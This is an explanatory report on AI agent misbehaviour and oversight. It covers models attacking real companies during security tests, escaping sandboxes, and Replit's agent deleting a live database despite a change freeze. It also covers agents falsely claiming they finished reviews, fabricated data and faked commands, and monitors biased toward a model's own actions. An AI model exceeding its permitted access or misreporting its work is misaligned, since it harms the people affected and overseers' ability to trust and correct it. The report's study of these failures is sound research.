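The models faced different exercises and evidence. A company name on a website is a much clearer clue than an unfamiliar security certificate. Opus 4.7 had four runs and the others one each, so chance could easily have changed the order. Anthropic also found the runs by looking for intrusions, so any run in which a model noticed the open connection and stopped immediately would not be among the six.

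Anthropic later compared nine models more fairly by restarting them from the same decision points. Their ranking depended heavily on the situation. On the next step of the Mythos 5 run, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, while Opus 5, a newer model, held back in all of them. In the research model's run, Opus 5 and the research model almost never held back, but the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. Only the newer Mythos 5.1 did consistently well, holding back in roughly 75% to 85% of reruns in each of the three situations.

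Each model in this experiment inherited another model's earlier actions, which may have affected its choice. So Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise in which models started from the beginning. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described the situation as fake in some way, correctly in this case. The experiment can't show what the same models would do to a real company.

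Newer results have the same limitation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, across more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 suspected that it was in a test more often than earlier models, so it might be staying within bounds because it expects to be watched.

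### The same model without the false statement

A separate test helps show how much the false statement mattered. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran one security challenge 122 times with several models. It deliberately left internet access on, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the models were not told to avoid using it.

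In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. If the two reports count the same runs, the other models did so in one of the remaining 79. All the models had the same challenge, so this is much better evidence than the July incidents that Mythos 5 was unusually prone to such behaviour.

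The institute could not be certain when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real. In later experiments, telling the model that a real person was on the other end did not reduce its attacks, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5 attacca GitHub durante un test di sicurezza*. The model often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated. It could evidently conclude this without being told that it had no internet access.

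### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an *alignment* failure, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. The models had believed what they were told, "arguably reasonably", and had done the task they were given. Anthropic's report also acknowledged that a model needs to understand its situation to act well, and that Claude had misunderstood its situation.

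These two positions are compatible only if the misunderstanding was reasonable. It was reasonable at the start of each run but became much less so as evidence accumulated. The misunderstanding also doesn't explain the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which attacked a company it had recognised as real.

Outside commentators focused mostly on operations. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, Willison (2026) called such tests spectacularly risky and urged laboratories to watch their sandboxes closely. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher interviewed in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), was concerned about the apparent lack of real-time monitoring and human oversight. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported that Kok Tin Gan, who runs a security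 firm, stressed the need to decide which powers an agent has and which actions require approval.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also traces the cause to how the tests were supplied, since one partner built all four exercises. But it criticizes Mythos 5 as well, for acting on "a false premise it defended against contrary evidence".

By September, Anthropic had largely accepted this criticism. It wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and *recklessness*, a willingness to pursue a task even when doing so could cause harm.

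Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos 5 also counts against a purely operational explanation. The company made a version with some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, but released one without them, partly because employees found it more usable. It now considers that choice a mistake. In a later experiment, a copy that received more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic also suspects that training in so many simulated environments makes its models too ready to conclude that they are in one.

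Anthropic says that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline, and the evidence doesn't contradict this. The internet connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but it doesn't explain why they kept attacking them.

### Who has checked Anthropic's account

Almost everything known about the four incidents comes from Anthropic, which chose the experiments and often used its own models to grade the results. It had a commercial interest in the milder July explanation, particularly because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The September report is more credible in this respect because its revised explanation reflects badly on the company. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine the most serious case.

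METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published its findings.

Two other METR publications are easy to confuse with that investigation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed a company document from August without wider access, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. METR's November report covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and is separate from the incident investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

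## AI models judging whether their own actions are allowed

Mythos 5 had to judge for itself whether each command stayed inside the exercise. Coding agents, which write and run software, make similar judgements in everyday work, such as when they review their own changes before proposing them for release or decide whether their next command is safe. Self-review takes little extra computation because the computer can reuse its earlier processing of the conversation.

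Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that the volume of AI-written code quickly exceeds what people can check thoroughly. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among routine requests, and only 13.6% refused it. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real users.

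Both Anthropic and OpenAI now offer modes in which a separate model call, rather than the agent, decides whether an action is allowed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that OpenAI separates these roles in its coding agent, Codex, because developers optimise the agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval step as an obstacle.

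### The same action, rated as the model's own

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured what happens when a model judges its own action. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, mostly with ratings of correctness or risk from 0 to 10. They presented the actions in three ways:

- **Same turn:** the model produced an action and rated it in a single reply.
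- **Previous turn:** the action appeared as the model's earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- **Neutral:** the action appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation.

*Self-attribution bias* is the tendency to rate an action more favourably in the first two formats than in the neutral one.

One task used SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs with tests that check whether a proposed patch works. For a security task, the researchers planted instructions that led the models to write insecure code, and kept only the patches that contained a vulnerability. Other tasks included 200 computer-use scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails, and a simulated company where an assistant could leak confidential documents. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions and ethical dilemmas.

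On the SWE-bench task, GPT-5's neutral ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99, meaning a random working patch had a 99% chance of being rated higher than a random failing one. The AUROC fell to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The drop came mainly from GPT-5 giving failing patches higher ratings.

In one setting, a model was five times more likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as its own. In a simulated company, a Claude Opus model sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 in the neutral format and at 0 when the leak was its own action. Reversals in which a model rated its own action as riskier were five to ten times less common. Every model showed the bias toward its own actions on some tasks, though not always on all of them.

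### Why tests on other people's code look better

The bias was strongest when the model had just generated the action. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches had an AUROC of 0.99, even when the conversation presented the patches as Sonnet's own.

Khullar and colleagues suggest that a model somehow recognises its own output, and that producing it acts as a commitment that biases later judgement, but they haven't identified the mechanism. The drop may also occur partly because whatever made a bad patch seem reasonable is still in the conversation when the model rates it. GPT-5 rated the same kind of patch accurately in a new conversation, so lack of ability doesn't explain the drop.

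This makes it misleading to test a monitor on a fixed set of actions that other models or people wrote. Developers often use such a set so that everyone can compare results on the same examples. That test would have missed the problem with GPT-5's patches, and the developer might have set the approval threshold too low.

In a hypothetical example, a model's ratings of other models' failing patches follow a bell curve with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the developer approves every patch rated above 6. The developer then approves about 2% of the failing patches. If the model rates its own failing patches two points higher, the developer approves about 25% of those. To find the real rate at which a model's own failing patches are approved, the developer has to test the model on actions it has just taken, in the format it will use in practice.

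Some models showed the bias even when judging actions they hadn't generated. In the 200 computer-use scenarios, they gave such actions lower risk ratings when the conversation presented the actions as their own.

### What reduced the bias

Presenting the action in the user's message of a new conversation avoided the bias. In that setting, a model's average rating of a patch usually differed by less than half a point between prompts that attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model, or to no one. A developer therefore can't test for the bias just by adding "you wrote this" to a neutral prompt.

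Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before answering had no consistent effect, possibly because the bias affects the reasoning as well as the final number.

Khullar and colleagues tested only short tasks, not agents that work through many steps. Their experiments therefore can't show whether an agent that has spent hours on a plan would be more committed to it or less influenced by its original decision.

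Claude Code goes further than using a new conversation by limiting what its classifier sees. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the commands' results. Including both made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Similarly, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.

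The classifier still missed about nine of 52 real actions of this kind (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, a mistake that a fresh reader can make even without the agent's bias. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change hasn't clearly agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

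### What a model might know about itself

The best argument for self-assessment is that a model may have information about itself that an observer lacks. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which you feel directly but other people have to infer from your face or words. A language model's nearest equivalent is its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. If a model could report on its activations reliably, it might reveal doubts about a target that its written reasoning left out.

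In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model could notice changes to its activations. To represent a word such as "bread", he recorded the activations when the model was asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an "injected thought". A trial counted as a success only if the model answered yes before the word had appeared in its output and then named the concept.

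Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best settings. Lindsey used several controls for guessing and other shortcuts:

- In 100 trials without an injection, the model never claimed to detect one.
- Injecting concepts during unrelated questions whose normal answer was "no" didn't produce more "yes" answers.
- Random patterns needed a stronger injection to have any effect, and even then the model noticed only 9 out of 100.

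These controls make lucky guessing a poor explanation, though zero false alarms in 100 trials is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The ability also depended heavily on how the question was worded. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed an injection.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The table includes a version of Gemma that had not yet been trained to be an assistant, and one from which the researchers removed the tendency to refuse requests.

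| Model | Detected an injection | Detected and named it | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Gemma, normal assistant | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma, refusals removed | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma, before assistant training | about 40% | – | 42.3% |

Before assistant training, Gemma reported an injection about equally often whether or not there was one, so its 40% detection rate doesn't show that it could detect injections. Removing refusals raised detection much higher, perhaps because assistant training teaches models to deny having internal states. But false alarms would be a problem in practice. If one conversation in 100 contained a real disturbance, only about 8% of the alarms from the model with refusals removed would be correct.

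Two other studies found that open models can detect injected concepts, but with weaknesses. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two models gave no false alarms in 30 and 50 control trials, but they often detected an injection and then named the wrong concept. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B was right 75.2% of the time under one prompt. When the prompt also included a document arguing that models can introspect, accuracy fell to 37.9% and the false alarm rate rose to 97%. Self-reports that change this much with the prompt would be a poor basis for enforcing a limit.

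Lindsey also forced a random word into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. When he injected the matching concept into the model's activations before the forced word, the model more often said it had intended the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the word did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to use some trace of its earlier activity to judge what it intended, and altering that activity can make the judgment wrong.

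### Whether this is introspection

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that these experiments show introspection. A model might notice only that something is unusual, without detecting that its activations have changed. To separate the two explanations, they added trials in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without directly changing its activations.

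Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often classified these trials as injections too. When Singh and colleagues offered "the text was manipulated" as a separate answer, Llama performed close to chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They could not repeat the test on the Claude models Lindsey studied, which might do better.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that Gemma detects a disturbance through internal features that respond to it and suppress the model's default answer of "no". This makes a simple bias towards "yes" an unlikely explanation, but a general detector of unusual states could work in the same way.

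Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier given only a numerical representation of the input text did as well as the models, so success in those experiments didn't require information private to the model.

A test involving temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, had a similar result. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) compared models' judgements of their own temperature with other models' judgements of the same prompt and text. The model that wrote the text was no more accurate than the others, according to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback*.

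Evidence is mixed on whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour outperformed a second model trained on the same records. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two smaller models to predict both themselves and each other, and found that each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own.

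### Predicting whether a model will break a rule

A developer deciding whether to trust an agent needs to know how often it will misbehave. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, which covered behaviours such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and violating policies, and compared the predictions with what the models did. In the table, a correlation of 1 means the predictions ranked the situations perfectly, and 0 means they were no help.

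| Information available | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16, same question about AI agents in general |
| Its past results in other situations | +0.19 | +0.28, a separate model given the same results |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28, same question about AI agents in general |
| Other models' measured behaviour | – | +0.53, without asking the model anything |

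More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general.

Other models' behaviour isn't always a good predictor of how a model will act either. In one of the tests of whether agents follow policies, the correlation between other models' behaviour and the target model's was −0.09, and the target model's own predictions reached at most +0.15. Models differ widely in such tests, so a developer has to test the particular model.

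### Which questions to ask the model

A model is most likely to have an advantage over observers on questions about its current processing, such as whether it meant to produce a particular output or which file it plans to delete next. An observer who sees only the commands so far has to guess. The developer can also record the model's activations and may be able to measure the same thing directly, so the model's advantage is greatest over outsiders who see only text.

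Models are less reliable at explaining why they acted. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested 11 frontier models on questions where a user's suggestion had changed the answer. Nine credited the suggestion in only 1% to 31% of those cases. If a sentence in a file led an agent to exceed its limits, the agent might well leave that out of its explanation.

A model also cannot determine from its own activations whether an address belongs to a real company or what the user has authorised, because those facts lie outside the model. It can reason about them, as Opus 4.7 did correctly when Anthropic asked who had authorised its attack, but an observer with the list of permitted targets can look up the answer.

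Models in these studies tend to judge their own actions too favourably, so a model's warning that it may be out of bounds deserves more weight than its assurance that it isn't. A sensible system could stop an agent because of the agent's own doubts, but require other evidence before letting it continue past a limit.

### Whether a second copy is independent

A second copy of the same model, in a new conversation, avoids the bias of having just produced the action. It still has the same training, so it may have the same blind spots. Khullar and colleagues' result of 0.99 shows that a fresh copy can judge some patches very well, but a figure that high also suggests that the failures in that set were easy to recognise.

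Studies of correlated errors help show how much a second model adds. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Counting only these questions avoids treating models as similar just because both are usually right. With four options, two models that picked their wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models.

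*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more similar as models became more capable. If that continues, more capable models will be better reviewers individually but less useful as second opinions.

Using a model from a different developer may not help much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better, and their judgments were about as correlated across companies as within the same company. This seems to conflict with the multiple-choice result, possibly because judging responses involves unstated standards, which models from different companies may have learned from similar data.

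A standard formula shows what correlation does to a vote among n judges, if every pair has the same correlation ρ (rho) between their errors:

equivalent number of independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.3, ten judges are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to only 3.3. The real correlation depends on the task, and the formula doesn't account for the possibility that errors may cluster in a few judges.

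Two models can make the same mistakes even when they are different kinds of model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper kind of automatic judge, on grading tasks. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Some of these shared errors may reflect unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters rather than a shared blind spot.

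A second copy of a model is a useful but only partly independent check on the first. It can catch a careless mistake or a decision that the first copy is committed to, especially if it doesn't read the first copy's explanations. It is much less likely to catch an error that comes from their shared training or instructions. If both prompts state that a machine has no internet access, both copies will assume this. A short program can test it by trying to open a connection from the machine, without relying on either copy's judgement.

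## AI agents' reports of their own work compared with the logs

An AI agent usually ends a task with a report on what it did, such as which files it read or which bugs it fixed. The software around the agent can also keep an *execution log*, a record of each command the agent ran and its result. Agents often *overclaim*, meaning they state or imply more work, or more compliance, than the log shows, even though self-assessment should work well here. Judging whether an action is allowed can be hard, but whether the agent opened a file is a simple fact, and the evidence is normally in the agent's own conversation.

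### Two judgements and four combinations

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, define the problem with two yes-or-no judgements about a task:

φ_exec = 1 if the log supports that the agent completed the task as required, otherwise 0

φ_report = 1 if the agent claims or strongly implies in its report that it completed the task, otherwise 0

The agent has overclaimed when φ_exec < φ_report.

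| φ_exec | φ_report | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The agent finished and claimed to have finished |
| 0 | 0 | The agent did not finish and admitted it |
| 0 | 1 | The agent did not finish but claimed that it had |
| 1 | 0 | The agent finished but did not claim to have finished |

Suppose a user asks an agent to review ten files. The agent opens seven but reports that it reviewed all ten. The log shows that it left three unopened, so φ_exec is 0 while φ_report is 1. If the agent had reported that it reviewed seven files and skipped three, both values would be 0 and the report would be faithful, although the work would be no better. Neither value measures degree, so φ_exec is 0 whether the agent opens one file or nine.

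An agent that uses a substitute, such as a web page in place of a file it couldn't open, still reports faithfully if it discloses the substitution. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a log can show that a report is false but not that the agent meant to mislead anyone.

An agent's claim that it stayed within its operating bounds can be checked against the logs in the same way as a claim that it completed a task. A single logged command can disprove the claim, but confirming it requires a log of everything the agent did.

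### Twelve models and five sets of files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test made up of five review tasks. Every tool worked and every file was available, so the agents could have finished the tasks.

| Task | Files to review | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
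| Security review of cloud infrastructure | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Check of a collection of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Work plan drawn from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

The planted defects included a fraud alarm with its response switched off and a backup job that reported success while failing. Before the test, the researchers confirmed that a model looking only at the relevant files reported each defect and stopped reporting it once they removed the defect.

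The study tested eight proprietary models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, each in its developer's coding tool, and four open-weight models in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks that involved code, which left 1,140 runs.

To establish which files an agent had opened, the researchers listed the lines in each file that appeared in no other file. They counted a file as opened if any command run by the agent, or by a helper agent working for it, returned at least one of those lines. Output that showed only the file's name didn't count. This standard is lenient, since one line out of hundreds was enough.

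Comparing an agent's report with the log also relies on the agent being unable to alter the log. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found clear evidence of faked commands in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the reports. It received the agent's final reply, any report the agent had saved, and the list of opened and unopened files, but not the full log. It classified each incomplete run by whether the agent had falsely claimed to have read everything, not mentioned the gap, or admitted it.

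When the researchers repeated every judgement eight times, all eight verdicts agreed in 705 of 774 runs. This agreement doesn't show that the verdicts were accurate, since the same model could repeat the same mistake. Most disagreements were about whether an agent had made a false claim or just stayed silent.

### False statements and silence

Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%). Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run *misleading* if the agent falsely claimed complete coverage or did not disclose the gap. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

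| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim | Silence | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 36 (59%) | 0 | 25 (41%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 39 (74%) | 1 (2%) | 13 (25%) |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 8 (10%) | 54 (66%) | 20 (24%) |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 44 (56%) | 31 (40%) | 3 (4%) |
| All twelve models | 774 | 409 (53%) | 213 (28%) | 152 (20%) |

Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 misled the user in about three-quarters of their incomplete runs. Fable almost always did so by making a false statement, while Grok usually did so by not mentioning the unfinished work.

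Some of the false statements greatly overstated the work done. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 claimed to have read all 221 modules of the payments service, "not a sample", but had left 46 unopened.

An agent's report can mislead by omission even when every statement in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". But an agent can compile a file without reading it, and GPT-5.6-terra did not mention that it had left 85 of the modules unopened, even though the instructions had asked agents to report the scope of their review.

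A reader can check a false statement in an agent's report against the log, but an omission leaves no specific claim to check. A user could partly solve this by requiring the agent to list every file it opened. The agent would then have to disclose what it had left out or make a false statement that a short program could disprove using the log.

The lenient standard probably misses some overclaiming. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol reported reading all 240 proofs but had read only 57% of the lines, and the researchers still counted the run as complete. Nearly 18% of the runs that opened every file read less than half of the lines.

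In a separate experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues either forbade agents from dividing the work among helper agents or required them to do so. With helpers, incomplete runs fell from 342 of 600 to 195, but the share of those runs with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from about 276 to 183, because more agents finished the job.

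These rates don't apply to everyday tasks. The researchers chose large, nested collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Anthropic's models. They also used a Claude model as judge, which could have favoured those models. The test measures claims about finished work, so it is only indirect evidence about agents' claims to have stayed within their bounds.

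### Missed defects

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 42.0% for agents that did not mention a gap in their review and 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

The agents that admitted a gap did worst, missing 76.8%. Many of these admissions came from the proof task, where the defects were harder to find, so the comparison partly reflects the mix of tasks. The 1.8 figure also pools all five tasks, so the same caution applies.

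Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not, so the missed defects come from the unread lines rather than the false claim. The claim makes the problem worse by removing the user's reason to look again. An agent that admits a gap may have found fewer defects, but its user knows that the review is unfinished.

### Ten announced fixes

A false report that a fault is fixed can spread harm further, because other people and agents may drop their precautions. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, checked ten reports of fixes on AITRAP, a platform they run where AI agents share solutions to problems. They took the ten reports from 179 announcements by the platform's coordinating account. Each report named a file and a change to it, and the researchers searched that file for the relevant code.

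Lei and Lei confirmed six of the ten announced fixes. In two of the other four cases, matching code was in a different file. In a third, it was in a file with the right name but in another directory. The fourth failure is doubtful, since the code appears to be in the named file and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own verdict. The detailed results don't support their summary's suggestion that some fixes may not exist anywhere. The announcements were unreliable about where a fix was, which is less serious than announcing a fix that was never made.

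Lei and Lei also checked each file's last modification date, and counted a claim as failed if that date was before the announcement. Three claims failed. But people normally fix a fault before they announce the fix, so an honest announcement would often fail this test.

The study is also weak evidence about AI agents in two other ways. It covers only ten claims, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74% by the researchers' own margin of error. The researchers also disclose that a human author operates the announcing account, so some of the claims may not come from an AI.

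Their method is still useful, because searching a named file for a named piece of code takes little effort and doesn't depend on anybody's opinion. It can't show that the code works, which would take a test that fails before the fix and passes after it.

### Detecting a false report from internal activity

Checking a report against a log requires someone to define what counts as completion for each kind of task. Xu and colleagues tried to avoid this by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It combines activations from the first step of a task, the last few steps before the report, and the report itself into a risk score between 0 and 1.

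They trained and tested it on 3,210 runs by three small open-weight models, two versions of Qwen3 and one of Gemma 3. Some tasks were solvable. Others were impossible, for example because the file reader was broken or the requested document did not exist, and people then judged whether the agent had claimed success.

The probe's AUROC was 0.91 to 0.93, depending on the model. The best language-model judge, which read the report and usually some of the log, scored 0.83 to 0.84. At its normal threshold, the probe caught 83% to 88% of the false reports, and roughly a quarter of its alarms were false.

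The overall AUROC of 0.92 may overstate how well the probe detects dishonesty. Every false report came from an impossible task, but 63% of the faithful reports came from solvable ones. A probe could separate the false reports from that 63% by detecting that a tool had failed, without any information about the honesty of the report. If it did so perfectly, it would need an AUROC of only about 0.79 at telling false reports from honest admissions of failure to reach 0.92 overall.

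The probe also performed worse on unfamiliar work. When Xu and colleagues left web research out of the training data for Qwen3-8B, the probe's AUROC on web research was 0.50, the same as guessing. Adding a small number of labelled examples raised the AUROC to 0.84.

A false answer can leave little for the probe to detect. In one case that the probe missed, the researchers asked an agent for the last ingredient in a recipe that was supposed to be in a presentation, but the presentation contained random text. The agent answered "Philosopher's Stone" without mentioning the problem, and the probe put the risk at 0.0004.

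Xu and colleagues also used the probe to trigger corrections: when its score was high, the system prompted the agent to compare its claims with its evidence and revise them. This reduced the share of false reports by about 41 percentage points on average. For Gemma under the standard prompt, the share fell from 58% to 18%. They ran this experiment only on impossible tasks, so it doesn't show how often a correction would make an agent withdraw a true claim.

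Each model needs its own probe, and whoever runs it needs access to the model's activations. A developer could run probes on its own products, but a customer who uses a closed model over the internet could not.

### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, he had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but the freeze existed only as an instruction. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, and nothing blocked the agent's command.

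When Lemkin questioned the agent, it admitted deleting the database and wrote that it had "panicked" and run database commands without permission, according to the exchange quoted by Tom's Hardware. It also told him that a *rollback*, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. Lemkin later posted that he tried a rollback and it worked (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data*, 2025).

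| What the agent told Lemkin | What proved true |
|---|---|
| It had deleted live data without permission | Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent deleted the data |
| A rollback could not restore the database | The rollback worked |
| It had destroyed every version of the database | A recoverable version existed |
| It had panicked when its queries came back empty | Nobody can verify this from the published exchange |

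Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, posted the confirmation on 20 July, according to NDTV, and added that backups could be restored with one click. The Stack points out that the company's introductory documentation also described rollbacks as covering database changes.

SaaStr accuses the agent of deception but also offers a more innocent explanation. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it may not have known about the rollback. If so, it could have told Lemkin that it didn't know whether recovery was possible. Instead it gave him a definite answer, which he believed.

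SaaStr writes that the agent tried to conceal the deletion. The agent had also produced fake data and false test results, but according to The Register, Lemkin complained about these before the deletion, so they can't have been meant to cover it up. They are the clearer examples of overclaiming, because they made unfinished work look finished. In its statement about recovery, however, the agent made the damage sound worse than it was.

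Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known then what he had since learned about AI. Most of the public detail comes from his posts and screenshots, which don't include a full log of the agent's commands.

### Forgetting, lost context and vague instructions

A false report can be unintentional. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*, so software often shortens or summarises older parts of a long conversation. An agent that no longer has a record of its early steps might base its report on what it was supposed to do rather than what it did.

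Smyth and colleagues tried to rule out lost context as an explanation by choosing collections that fit the windows of all the proprietary models. The proofs filled 76% of the smallest window and the other collections no more than 27%. The proof task may have left less room than this suggests, because the agent's commands and reasoning also take up space. The researchers acknowledge that context limits could have played a part for the open-weight models. Lost context is still a poor explanation for the agent that opened one proof and claimed 240, because it had so little in its context to lose.

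Just before the agent writes its report, a researcher could test for forgetting by giving it a list of the files it had opened. If false claims disappeared, forgetting would be the likely cause.

Vague instructions are sometimes a better defence. Someone who asks for a review of a large program may be happy with a careful sample, and an agent that reviews one has done nothing wrong. This weakens the case against agents that didn't mention the files they left out, but it doesn't excuse an agent's claim that it read every file.

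Xu and colleagues found that instructions can substantially change how often agents make false reports. Under a neutral prompt, Qwen3-8B made false reports on 74% of the impossible tasks and Gemma on 58%. Even with an explicit instruction to report anything the agent could not verify, the rates were still 33% and 38%. The agents could evidently report many of these failures correctly when told to, so they had not simply forgotten them.

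Another possibility is that a model writes the report that normally follows a completed task. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one defective proof to check. In runs where it approved the proof, the model often restated the faulty step in its correct textbook form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. That looks more like recalling a familiar proof than reading the one supplied, and it would produce false reports without any intent to mislead.

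Training could encourage agents to claim success falsely. If the people or programs that grade an agent see only its report, a convincing claim of success earns the same reward as real success and takes less effort. Smyth and colleagues consider this plausible but did not test it. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained its later GPT-5 model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 94% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench.

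Self-attribution bias could lead an agent to rate half-finished work as good enough. It can't explain a mistake about which files the agent opened.

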